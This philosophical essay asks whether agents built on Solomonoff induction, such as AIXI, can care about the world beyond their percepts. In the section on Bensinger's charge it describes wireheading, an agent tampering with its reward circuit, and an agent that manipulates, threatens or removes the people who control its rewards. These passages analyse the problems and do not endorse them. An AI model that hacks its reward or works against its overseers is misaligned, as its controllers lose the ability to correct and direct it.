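# Can agents driven by prediction of sensory input have non-solipsistic motivation?

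## Predicting a sensory stream with algorithmic probability

Universal prediction, or Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of how to predict a sequence of data without knowing what produces it. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. Starting in 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with decision theory, the theory of rational choice, to create AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts the results of each possible action and takes the one it expects to turn out best. No computer can carry out AIXI's calculations, but researchers use it as a reference point for what a very capable learning agent would do.

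Such an agent learns everything through a stream of inputs, and in the standard design its reward is one of those inputs. Critics conclude that it can want only certain inputs for itself. An agent has solipsistic preferences if its final goals concern only its own states or inputs, whatever it believes exists around it. It might have an accurate picture of a burning house with people inside, and care about the people only so far as the fire changes its inputs. This differs from philosophical solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, or that one can know of nothing else. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) includes a version of the critics' worry in a list of largely unexplored questions, namely whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths or friends.

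### The loop between agent and environment

In this theory, an agent is anything that receives inputs and produces outputs. In each time cycle, the agent performs an action, such as moving a limb, and then receives a percept from the environment, such as a camera image. The sequence of percepts is the sensory stream, and the sequence of actions and percepts together is the history, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, where $a$ is an action and $e$ is a percept. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) lets both the agent's next action and the next percept depend on the whole history. It does not assume that situations recur, because they hardly ever do when percepts are as large as video images.

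The easiest starting point is an agent that only watches and predicts the next symbol. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that one can recast any problem of inductive reasoning, from tomorrow's weather to the colour of the next raven, as this kind of prediction, in which the task is to continue a sequence.

### Programs as hypotheses

A hypothesis about the sequence is a computer program that prints it. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. For any finite stretch of data, infinitely many programs print that stretch and then continue in different ways. To predict what comes next, the theory therefore needs a rule for weighing the programs that fit the data.

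Solomonoff's rule gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that each extra bit halves the weight. To see where the number comes from, imagine feeding the machine a random program by tossing a coin for every bit. The chance that the coin spells out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The universal prior probability of a string $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

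$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine (the choice of machine changes the lengths somewhat), $p$ is a program, and $x*$ means "$x$ followed by anything". Rathmanner and Hutter relate this sum to two old maxims. It includes every program that reproduces the observations, as Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with them, and it gives shorter programs more weight, as William of Ockham advised preferring simple theories.

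The probability that the next symbol after $x$ is 1 equals $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. Probabilities revised in light of the data are called posterior probabilities. As a small example, suppose that only three programs fit the data so far.

| Program | Length | Weight | Posterior | Prints next | Posterior after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 bits | 1/128 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.89 |
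| C | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.11 |

The weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. Dividing each by their sum, 41, gives the first column of posteriors. Since A prints 0 next while B and C print 1, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 0.78 and 1 a probability of 0.22. Then a 1 arrives, which permanently rules out A. The remaining weights, 8 for B and 1 for C, add up to 9, so their posteriors rise to 8/9 and 1/9.

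This is the simplest case of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. A program that prints a definite symbol gives a probability of either 1 or 0, so its weight either stays the same or drops to zero. Hypotheses that involve chance, such as a biased coin, give probabilities in between and lose weight gradually. The weights of B and C are still in the ratio 8 to 1, as they were before any data came in, and the ratio will hold as long as both print the same symbols, so C can overtake B only if B prints a wrong one.

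### What the theorems guarantee

If some program generates the sequence, the predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes, even over an infinite run. A wrong forecast means that programs that failed to print the right symbol held at least half of the remaining weight, and the predictor then discards them. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below the weight of the true program, which the predictor never discards. If that program is ten bits long, its weight is 1/1024, so the predictor can make at most ten mistakes.

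*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser bound of $2\ln 2$, or about 1.4, errors per bit of the program's length, and another bound that also covers random sources. For random sources, the natural measure of error is the gap between the forecast probability and the true one. Hutter's 2003 article reports Solomonoff's result that the expected squares of these gaps sum over all time to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the gaps must shrink towards zero.

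Although the predictor makes few errors on a computable sequence, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also shows that its remaining uncertainty about the next symbol shrinks more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero. The theorem also assumes that the source is computable. In *Solomonoff induction*, a critical overview, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that this is an assumption about nature that is hard to evaluate.

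He also doubts that simplicity explains why the predictor converges. The proof relies on every computable hypothesis having some positive weight, however small. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to each actual symbol, its total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most $-\log w$, where $w$ is that hypothesis's starting weight. With Solomonoff's weights, this bound is the length of the hypothesis's program in bits. A predictor with different positive weights would also converge eventually, but it would favor different hypotheses at the start. This seems right, and it means that the convergence theorem alone cannot show that short programs are more likely to be true.

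### Why no computer can run it

Legg shows in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable predictor is universal, because each one fails to learn some computable sequence. For any computable predictor that outputs a definite guess, a program can repeatedly run the predictor on the sequence so far and print the opposite symbol. The resulting sequence is computable and hardly more complex than the predictor, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

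Probabilistic guesses don't help, because the program can always print a symbol to which the predictor assigned a probability of at most one half. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) concludes that a computable general-purpose predictor can, at best, match only a restricted class of other predictors.

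The sum cannot be computed exactly because some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general test can identify them in advance. Running more programs for longer gives approximations that approach $\xi(x)$ from below. But a forecast is a ratio of two such numbers, so its approximations can rise or fall, and a later one may be less accurate than an earlier one.

### The AIXI rule

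An agent that acts needs forecasts of what would follow each action, and it needs a way to rank what follows. AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Each percept therefore has two parts, an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. In cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles, Hutter's 2012 overview has AIXI choose

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

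The formula is easier to read from the right. The last sum is the universal prior again, with actions added. Each program $q$ takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. The sum includes every $q$ that prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m$ in response to the actions $a_1\dots a_m$. The earlier percepts have already happened, so programs that contradict them contribute nothing. The later percepts are one possible future, and the sum is that future's weight.

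The square bracket adds up the rewards in this future. The remaining sums run over all possible future percepts, giving a weighted average of the total reward. (Strictly, one should divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history, but this would not change which action ranks highest.) Each max stands for one of the agent's later choices and assumes that it will pick the best action given what it has seen by then. Max and sum alternate because actions and percepts do, much as a chess program's search alternates between its own moves and the opponent's. The first term, $\arg\max$, picks the action with the highest average.

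So the reward is part of the percept. The bracket adds up the rewards, and $q$ must also print each reward next to the observation. AIXI must therefore predict its reward just as it predicts the next camera image. The sum in the bracket does not depend on what happens inside $q$ while it produces those symbols.

Hutter's practical reason for this arrangement in 2003 was that people would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to dictate what counts as good. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. For a humanoid robot, Hutter later suggested a mixture of battery level, the condition of the robot's body and marks from a teacher.

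*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. The error bounds for prediction also do not carry over to AIXI, because no agent that acts can satisfy bounds of that kind, as Hutter conceded in 2003.

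Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as limit-computable, which means that a program could keep revising its guess at AIXI's choice and eventually settle on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI as usually defined is not limit-computable, although a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best one is.

Simplified versions of AIXI can run on real computers. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one can view training very large sequence predictors on internet-scale data as a resource-bounded approach to universal compression. They say the broader argument that current methods could lead all the way to superintelligence is neither complete nor conclusive.

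### Forecasts and goals are separate parts

AIXI has two components, a predictor and a utility function, and one can replace either without changing the other. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) writes the predictor as $\rho$, which gives the probability of a sequence of percepts given the agent's actions, and the utility function as $R$, which assigns a value to that sequence and so determines what the agent wants. Summed reward is only one example of $R$.

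Suppose programs B and C, with posteriors of 8/9 and 1/9, also take actions as input, and the agent has one cycle left in which to pull a left or a right lever. Under B, the left lever produces a red light and a reward of 1, while the right lever produces a green light and a reward of 0. Under C, the levers are swapped. AIXI pulls the left lever because its expected reward is 8/9, compared with 1/9 for the right. An agent with the same predictor but a utility function that counts green lights pulls the right lever. The two agents agree on every probability, and more data would make each better at achieving its own goal without moving it closer to the other's.

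In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace summed reward with a general utility function on histories of actions and percepts, so percepts need not contain a reward. They prove that a best policy exists whenever this function is continuous. Among earlier proposals of this kind, they highlight Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which value surprise instead of reward. All these utility functions still take the agent's history as input. Separating goals from forecasts therefore removes the need for a reward signal, but does not by itself give the agent goals about the world beyond its senses.

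An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. (Wyeth and Hutter write "terminal" for "final".) AIXI's only final goal, specified by its utility function, is total reward. Any other goal an AIXI robot might pursue is instrumental and follows from its forecasts. It would keep its battery charged if the programs with most weight predicted no further reward from a flat one. It would be kind to its teacher if kindness raised its marks, and Hutter's 2012 list of possible behaviours also includes manipulating or threatening the teacher for the same reason. If the marks were certain to keep coming with the teacher gone, AIXI would no longer have a reason to look after the teacher.

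## The argument that such an agent can want only experiences

Preference solipsism, or having solipsistic preferences, is independent of both kinds of philosophical solipsism, which concern what exists and what anyone can know. A person can hold any one of the three and reject the other two.

Someone can believe that no other minds exist, or that nobody can know whether they do, without having solipsistic preferences, which concern only one's own experiences. Suppose the last survivor of a plague correctly believes that hers is the only mind left. She knows about things she never experienced, such as how the plague spread in countries she never visited, and she spends her days repairing a library because the people who built it wanted it to last. Even a stricter solipsist, who thinks the library is also in her mind, can wish that it were not. A sceptic who holds that nobody can know whether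 other people have feelings may still think it likely that they do, and give money to a hospital for that reason. A con man who cares only about his own enjoyment does have solipsistic preferences, even if he is certain that his victims exist and knows their feelings better than their friends do.

"Experience" here loosely means the data AIXI receives as percepts. The argument does not depend on whether AIXI is conscious of them.

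### Bensinger's charge

The charge of preference solipsism against AIXI comes from Rob Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI* and the post that preceded it on the forum LessWrong. He developed a criticism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had pointed out that AIXI's formula scores sense data. One can rewrite it to score any feature of that data, such as the number of red pixels from the camera, but not a feature of the outside world.

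Yudkowsky illustrated the kind of goal he thought was missing with a toy problem in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. The problem is to specify an agent that tries to make gliders, without telling it beforehand that its world is a grid. He called this unsolved, even with unlimited computing power.

Bensinger's example uses AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a large enough computer could run because it limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Suppose AIXItl sees the world only through an outward-facing camera. From its shadow, a reflection or the dent it leaves in a wall, it can work out that the camera is attached to a computer, and in time it can learn which circuit registers its rewards. It then finds that this circuit's state predicts its rewards better than anything else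 does. It tampers with the circuit because doing so brings in reward more reliably than any work on the task its programmers intended.

Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments that stimulated animals' brains with electricity. Hutter, who invented AIXI, accepts that the problem is real. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) starts from the observation that reinforcement learners have an incentive to short-circuit the reward sensor, and proposes a different kind of agent for that reason. Bensinger distinguishes AIXI's case from addiction because an addict loses sight of other things he wants, whereas AIXI has no other final goals and so is making no mistake by its own standards.

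In Bensinger's dialogue, a character named Xia, who defends AIXI, suggests training the agent by punishing it a little whenever it does something dangerous, such as going near the edge of a cliff. Bensinger answers that the agent would notice a pair of hands moving towards the punishment button each time, and would correctly suspect that the punishments would stop if the hands were gone. It would still care about the hands, and everything else outside it, only for their effect on its inputs.

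### What the AIXI specialists replied

Bensinger sent drafts to three AIXI researchers and published their comments without their names. One granted that AIXI might learn to hack its reward signal, "like humans doing drugs", and that this would be fine from AIXI's point of view. This researcher cared more about whether the people controlling the reward could still get the agent to do what they wanted. The researcher thought they could at first, by giving very bad rewards for any experiment with the signal, much as adults teach children, but that this might be very hard to keep up over long periods. The researcher also suggested a pessimistic variant of AIXI, which might be easy to control but would need pushing to do anything.

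Another specialist, addressing belief, replied that human children start with an egocentric picture of the world and slowly learn that a third-person picture is more useful, and that a Solomonoff predictor could do the same. This reviewer thought the dialogue was good philosophy but potentially interesting only for an AIXI far more intelligent than humans, and warned that verbal arguments are seldom conclusive. The remaining specialist raised the separate problem that AIXI eventually stops exploring, so some environments can seem safe to it and then change.

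None of these replies gives AIXI a final goal outside its reward. The comparison with children comes closest, but a better picture of the world would not change the con man's motives. Good training would also give the agent only instrumental reasons to behave well, like the robot that is kind to its teacher to earn marks. The charge of preference solipsism seems to me correct when made against AIXI itself.

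### The argument in steps

With AIXI, one can read the final goal straight off the formula, where the bracket adds up rewards and nothing else. The wider claim is that any agent built on a universal predictor must be a preference solipsist, whatever goal its designers try to give it. That claim needs an argument, which runs as follows:

1. The agent judges its hypotheses only by the percepts they output, so its hypotheses are about percepts.
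2. A goal can be defined only on what the hypotheses are about.
3. So the agent's goals concern only its percepts.
4. A goal that concerns only one's own percepts is solipsistic.
5. So all the agent's motives are solipsistic.

Bensinger allows that an agent could keep Solomonoff induction and still have preferences about its environment, though he doubts this would be easy.

Step 1 starts from the fact that a program remains a candidate only if it prints the percepts received so far, and assumes that the program is therefore about percepts. A jury uses the exhibits in court to judge two accounts of a murder, but the accounts are about the murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI's learning as narrowing down the class of environments it might live in, which treats the programs as hypotheses about environments.

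Bensinger's own view is closer to step 1. In the comments under his dialogue, he wrote that the hypotheses of an agent like AIXI are all about its internal states and their possible causes, so it cannot directly represent a world without itself. Even a program that halts would represent the end of everything, not a world that continues after AIXI. He proposes adding bridge hypotheses, which state how physical events in a modelled world produce the agent's percepts.

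A statistician who posts as Cyan answered him with a distinction from Bayesian statistics. Suppose an inspector tests a hundred bulbs from a warehouse. She can use the results to forecast her next piece of data, which is whether the next bulb will work. She can also use them to estimate the share of faulty bulbs in the whole warehouse, even though she will never test most of them. Cyan argued that a sequence predictor likewise forecasts its inputs, but the programs it uses to make those forecasts can model entire universes, including states that do not contain the agent.

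Cyan has the stronger argument about step 1. A program that computes the weather on the far side of the planet still does so if the agent checks only the last line of its output. Bensinger's objection does show that the program need not label which part of its calculation is the weather and which part is the agent. A high-weight program would count as evidence against step 1 if parts of it tracked unobserved things and it forecast correctly when those things later came into view. Step 1 would still hold if the best programs were just long tables of percepts.

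### Can a goal reach past the percepts?

Step 2 is also an assumption. For a fixed sequence of actions, an agent with goals on its history ranks its options by the first of these sums, but one can just as well write down the second:

$$\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(a_1e_1\dots a_me_m)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,a_1\dots a_m)$$

In both sums, $q$ runs over the programs that fit the past. In the first, the utility function $u$ receives only the actions and the percepts that $q$ prints. In the second, $u$ receives $q$ itself, so utility can depend on what happens inside the program. For example, two programs may print identical percepts while one models people in a burning house and the other models an empty house. The second sum can give these programs different utilities, which the first cannot do.

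Alex Mennen made a proposal of this sort in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, after the complaint that an agent with goals defined on its inputs would hack those inputs to observe only good things. In the comments on Bensinger's post, jimrandomh likewise saw no reason to define a Solomonoff-inspired agent's goals only on its sensory channel, since its designers could define them on a world model.

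Other readers asked how anyone would build this. One pointed out that the agent has immediate access only to its perceptions. Another could not see how to write a function that assigns a sensible utility to the state of an arbitrary Turing machine. A more technical objection appears in the discussion of *Save the princess*, another forum post on AIXI and utility functions. If the environment is at least as computationally complex as the agent, none of the agent's programs simulates the environment's true state. The predictor may still forecast percepts better than any computable predictor, but the utility function is never applied to that true state. These objections make the second sum hard to use, but they do not show that it is meaningless. A working agent that pursues a goal about something it infers but never receives as a percept would refute step 2.

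Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 uses "concern" in a different sense from step 3, although it looks like a mere definition. In step 3, a goal concerns percepts if it takes them as input, whereas in step 4 it concerns percepts if they are what the agent ultimately wants.

To see the difference, imagine an agent that minds a baby through a video monitor on a cold night. It can repair the heater, or it can play a recording of a sleeping baby into the monitor. Either way, its screen will show a sleeping baby. Let its utility be the probability that the baby is warm, given the history. Suppose that this comes to 0.95 after the repair and 0.4 after the recording. The agent repairs the heater. Its utility function takes only the history as input, and the percepts are the same in both cases, but the history also records what the agent did. (If someone else had secretly swapped the video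 feed, the agent would be fooled, but so would a loving parent.)

This works in general. Let $g(q)$ be the value of what happens inside program $q$ under the agent's policy, and let $w(q\mid h)$ be the posterior probability of $q$ after the history $h$. Define the utility of a history as

$$u(h)=\sum_q w(q\mid h)\,g(q)$$

Averaging $u$ over the possible histories gives the same number as averaging $g$ over the programs directly, because the average of a conditional average is the overall average. An agent with utility function $u$ therefore chooses as if its goal were about the modelled world. But $u$ must then contain a way of inferring the state of the world from percepts. Jimrandomh had complained that a utility function confined to the sensory channel is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it".

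Step 5 follows from the earlier steps, provided that "motives" means final goals. Nobody denies that AIXI can have instrumental goals about things such as batteries and teachers.

The argument as a whole is also open to doubt, because it would apply to people. They too can check their beliefs only against what they sense. If that were enough to make all beliefs and goals about sensations, the plague survivor could not want the library to last. One commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, accepted the comparison and held that human preferences have much the same problem as AIXI's. Anyone who thinks people do care about things beyond their own experience must reject step 1, 2 or 4, or explain why it holds for a universal predictor but not for a human.

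### Four tests for a non-solipsistic motive

The argument depends on what a goal is about, so it helps to consider choices in which a goal about percepts and a goal about the world would lead to different actions.

One test of whether an agent wants only experiences is whether it would accept a device that supplies the best percepts it could ever receive, rewards included, while the world outside goes on without its help. Researchers on AIXI call such a device a delusion box, and Robert Nozick's experience machine is the philosophers' version for humans. The agent has to know beforehand that the percepts are fake, and the device has to be reliable, because an agent might otherwise refuse only for fear of a breakdown. AIXI would accept the device. Bensinger expects a smart AI that values things outside its head to refuse, because it would not expect deceiving itself to improve the world.

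One test of whether an agent wants only experiences is whether it will give up reward for a result it will never observe. Suppose the agent can give up one unit of reward to free a miner trapped behind a mountain, and no news of the miner will ever reach it. If its total reward would otherwise be 10, AIXI leaves the miner where he is, because freeing him would reduce the total to 9. An agent whose utility function includes the miner's state in its model frees him whenever it values his rescue at more than one unit. The test requires that the result have no later effect on the agent's percepts, since otherwise the agent could be freeing the miner to gain more reward later.

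Another test is whether an agent will give up reward for a result that occurs after its own end. In its last cycle, for example, it might give up some reward to leave a warning for whoever comes next. The warning is worth nothing to AIXI, because the sum of rewards it maximizes stops at $r_m$. An agent whose goal covers unobserved events, but only those within its lifetime, could pass the test with the miner and fail this one.

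An agent might also fail because it cannot represent its own death, which is a fault in its beliefs rather than its goals. The specialists and Bensinger disagree about whether AIXI has this fault. One specialist noted that AIXI's hypotheses include programs whose output stops, which one can interpret as a belief in death. The prior probability of death at time $t$ would be about $2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $t$. The specialist thought that suitable experience could raise this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but had no proof.

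Another test is whether the agent still cares about someone whose welfare no longer affects its reward. We cut the link between the teacher's wellbeing and the robot's marks, make sure the robot knows, and see whether it keeps helping. AIXI stops as soon as helping means giving up any reward. This test is stricter than the others, because an agent can fail it without being a solipsist. For example, an agent that wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible would refuse the fake stream, and would make sacrifices for paperclips that it will never see or that someone will make after it ceases to exist, but it has no concern for the teacher.

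A pass on this last test can mislead in a different way. An agent whose utility function counts pictures of a smiling teacher, and ignores reward, would keep the teacher happy after the link is cut. To detect this, a tester would have to offer it fake pictures as well. An agent that learned to help when helping was rewarded may also keep helping for a while out of habit. The tests therefore work best on an agent whose forecasts can be inspected, so that testers can confirm that it expects nothing in return before they count its choice as evidence of what it wants.

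## Whether the predictor believes in a world beyond its senses

Step 1 of the argument is that the predictor's hypotheses are about percepts, because it can check them only against percepts. But a program can compute a lot before it prints a symbol, including things that no percept shows. We will say that the predictor believes in something, such as a moon behind a cloud, if programs that compute it hold most of the posterior weight.

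### Why hidden things make programs shorter

In a hypothetical setup, four model trains run on separate loops of track that are 7, 11, 13 and 17 sections long. Each loop runs through a tunnel except for one section, which lies in front of a camera. At every tick, each train moves forward one section, and the camera sends a 1 if at least one train is in view and a 0 otherwise.

The camera's stream repeats only after 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 17,017 ticks. A program that stores one full cycle and replays it must be about 17,017 bits long. Another program stores the length of each loop and the position of each train. Those eight numbers take at most 40 bits, and the code that moves the trains and checks the view might take a few hundred more.

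The second program is short because it tracks the trains in the tunnel, and four positions account for every 1 in the stream. If someone moves the camera into the tunnel, a small change to the program lets it correctly forecast what the camera will show, which the list cannot do. This is good evidence that the program is about trains.

After only twenty ticks, though, a program that just prints those twenty bits is shorter than one that models the trains. The printing program grows by one bit per tick while the train program stays the same size, so the train program is shorter after a few hundred ticks. Step 1 may therefore be roughly true of a predictor that has seen very little.

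### Counting the bits that locate the observer

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, does this kind of accounting for physics. A hypothesis there has two parts. A program $q$ computes a whole universe, and a program $s$ reads off the stream that one particular observer receives. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, the best one has the smallest

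$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s).$$

Without $s$, theories that predict nothing would win. For example, writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in a row produces a string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe (assuming that the record is finite). A tiny program can print this string, but to predict anything, one has to know where in the string one is, and specifying that place takes about as many bits as writing out the record. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) presents Hutter's rule as a solution to the same problem in multiverse theories, which include so many universes that they predict nothing.

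In an ordinary universe, specifying an observer's location takes few bits. Hutter guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. He estimates that about $3\times10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so 75 bits can pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person among seven billion. The total is 111 bits, or about fourteen letters of text.

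This leaves out two terms that Hutter discusses separately. The program $s$ must also specify how the observer's eyes or camera turn their surroundings into signals. And if the laws involve chance, the total must include $-\log_2$ of the probability that the laws gave to the actual observations. So the total grows with the stream, but only by the part that the laws don't predict.

Suppose a camera sends a million bits per second, the laws leave a tenth of this unpredictable, and describing the camera takes another million bits. The raw listing grows by a million bits per second. The world program starts at about 1.16 million bits and grows by 100,000 bits per second, so it becomes shorter than the raw listing after about 1.3 seconds. Only the size of the laws and the location comes from Hutter, and the other figures are invented. But even if the world program's starting length were a thousand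 times greater, it would become shorter than the raw listing within half an hour.

A program that models a world can easily be shorter than a raw listing of the images. It is harder to improve on a program that compresses the images by finding patterns in them, without modeling any world behind them. Hutter's comparison of two models of the planets applies here. The geocentric model describes the planets more or less as they look from Earth, so its $s$ is simple. The heliocentric model needs an extra calculation to turn orbits around the Sun into positions in our sky. If the two predict equally well, the heliocentric model is better only if its simpler laws save more bits than this calculation adds.

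Hutter attributes to young children a theory in which the observer is always at the centre. This theory also doesn't have to specify the observer's location, but it has to describe everything as it looks from the observer's position. When the observer turns around, the whole image changes although hardly anything in the room has moved. A program that models the room can explain this with a single change of viewpoint.

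None of this proves that an outside world exists. Hutter assumes that there is an objective world and that it is computable. He adds only that one might try to argue that a non-trivial $q$ in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality. A trivial $q$ prints the percepts and $s$ merely copies them, which is the form every hypothesis takes in step 1.

Hutter's construction also answers Bensinger's complaint that AIXI's hypotheses cannot directly represent a world without AIXI. $q$ could output a record of the universe from the big bang to its end, with the observer present for a tiny part of it. If the observer dies, $s$ prints zeros from then on while the record continues.

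Hutter's observer only watches, but AIXI also acts, so its programs would also have to specify where its actions enter the world, for example which motors they drive. These programs could compute AIXI's body but not AIXI itself or its equals, because AIXI is not computable.

### Starting from first-person predictions

The physicist Markus Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, starts from the question of what an agent should expect to experience next, without assuming an objective world. He makes two postulates. The first is that a "self state", an abstract pattern such as the information in a brain, fully describes an agent at a given moment. The second is that a universal method of induction gives the probability of each possible next state.

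In Müller's simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a string of bits $x$, and the chance that a 1 comes next is essentially Solomonoff's $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. A predictor uses this formula to guess what some process will do, but Müller treats the formula as the law of nature, with no further process behind it.

He then derives something like a world from a theorem he calls inverse Solomonoff induction. Let $\mu$ be any computable process that produces bits, possibly with some randomness, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for it. With probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the chances the agent faces converge to those of $\mu$. From then on, one can treat the agent as part of a larger computation with simple laws. The computation may include a brick falling towards the agent's foot, which explains the pain that follows.

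The theorem guarantees each world only a minimum chance. This minimum is largest for simple worlds, but for a program of 20,000 bytes it is $2^{-160{,}000}$. The theorem by itself does not show that an agent is likely to end up in any lawful world. Müller also regards the worlds as extremely convenient, and hence meaningful, fictions.

Müller concedes in *Law without law* (2017), his earlier technical paper, that this starting point is "in some sense solipsistic". He responds by considering what happens when one agent meets another. Suppose Alice finds herself in a lawful world and sees her friend Bob, whose brain encodes a self state. The laws of Alice's world give probabilities for what Bob's brain will do next. The second postulate, applied to Bob's self state alone, gives probabilities for what Bob will experience next. If these probabilities differed, Alice might see Bob watching a sunrise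 while Bob most likely went on to experience something else.

Müller argues that the two sets of probabilities agree in everyday cases. Bob's brain contains so much data about his surroundings that a good method of induction could recover the laws of Alice's world from it. In the bit model, he proves that the two sets converge as Bob takes in more data. Alice and Bob then share a world, and Alice can make Bob happy by hugging him.

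The agreement can fail when Bob's self state contains too little information to determine the world that Alice sees around him. In Müller's example, Charlie lives in a simple simulated world on someone's computer, and the owner places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. Charlie's self state contains no information about the rabbit, so induction still predicts an ordinary day, and by the second postulate that is probably what Charlie experiences. The owner, however, sees the figure on the screen react with astonishment.

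Müller calls this figure a "probabilistic changeling". She may well be conscious and remember Charlie's past, but she is a very unlikely continuation of Charlie. He says the same about Boltzmann brains, which form from random fluctuations with false memories. Some theories of the universe imply that they greatly outnumber ordinary brains. But induction from orderly memories predicts more order, so he concludes that nobody should expect a Boltzmann brain's experiences, however many such brains there are.

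Müller answers the charge of solipsism by saying that all possible self states exist as mathematical objects and that the number of agents is not well defined. This will reassure few people who worry about solipsism, and the design of a universal predictor does not require the second postulate. Müller considers the bit model preliminary, partly because its agents never forget anything.

The mathematics is still relevant to step 1. Müller assumes only a single stream and a rule for continuing it, yet he still ends up reasoning about bricks and friends. But he remarks in a note that a world can be inferred by induction only "up to predictive equivalence". Induction from Charlie's data could lead to the simulated world alone or to a larger world that contains the computer running the simulation, since both give Charlie the same experiences.

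### Programs that agree on every percept

Predictive equivalence is the main difficulty for the claim that the predictor believes in an outside world. If two programs print the same percepts whatever the agent does, the ratio of their weights never changes. So if they differ only in things the agent can never observe, directly or indirectly, the prior alone determines which gets more weight.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar case in a 2008 essay, "Belief in the Implied Invisible". A spaceship travels so far that, because the universe is expanding, no signal from it can ever reach home again. Nobody at home can check whether the ship still exists. Yudkowsky argues that we should believe it does, because the simplest laws that fit what we have seen do not make ships vanish at that point. Laws that made them vanish would need an extra clause. Ockham's razor, as he understands it, penalises the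 length of the laws, not the number of things they imply.

Solomonoff's rule gives the same answer. Suppose a clause deleting everything that can no longer affect the agent adds 20 bits to a program. The program without the clause then has $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much weight. The agent will be almost certain that the ship still exists, and no later percept will change that.

This shows what the predictor believes, but not that it is right. As Sterkenburg pointed out, the convergence theorem gives no reason to think that short programs are more likely to be true. This hardly matters for percepts in the long run, because the data eventually correct a bad prior, but no data will ever correct a mistake about the ship.

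### A penalty on running time

A different prior can reverse this verdict. Hutter ignores how long a program takes to run, and points out that the quantum theory of electricity and magnetism is no less correct for being a nightmare to compute. An agent built from real hardware has to care. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. In a simplified version, a program of $\ell$ bits that takes $t$ steps to print the data has the weight

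$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{t},$$

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit.

The clause that deletes everything out of reach still adds 20 bits to the program, but it also removes the need to compute most of a large universe. If that makes the program a trillion times faster, it gains about 40 bits under the new prior, which puts it 20 bits ahead of the program without the clause. With exactly the same percepts, an agent that gave million-to-one odds in favour of the ship's existence under the old prior now gives million-to-one odds against it.

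The predictor may leave out other people's inner lives for the same reason. Suppose that simulating brains takes up nearly all of a program's running time, and that another program simulates one brain in full and replaces the other eight billion with quick rules that produce the same behaviour. The second program runs up to eight billion times faster, which gives it an advantage of about 33 bits. To keep that advantage, the rules must add less than 33 bits to the program's length, or about four letters of text. That seems impossible for people the agent talks to, because what they say depends on what they think. But a program can leave out people who never affect the agent, since it needs no rules for their behaviour.

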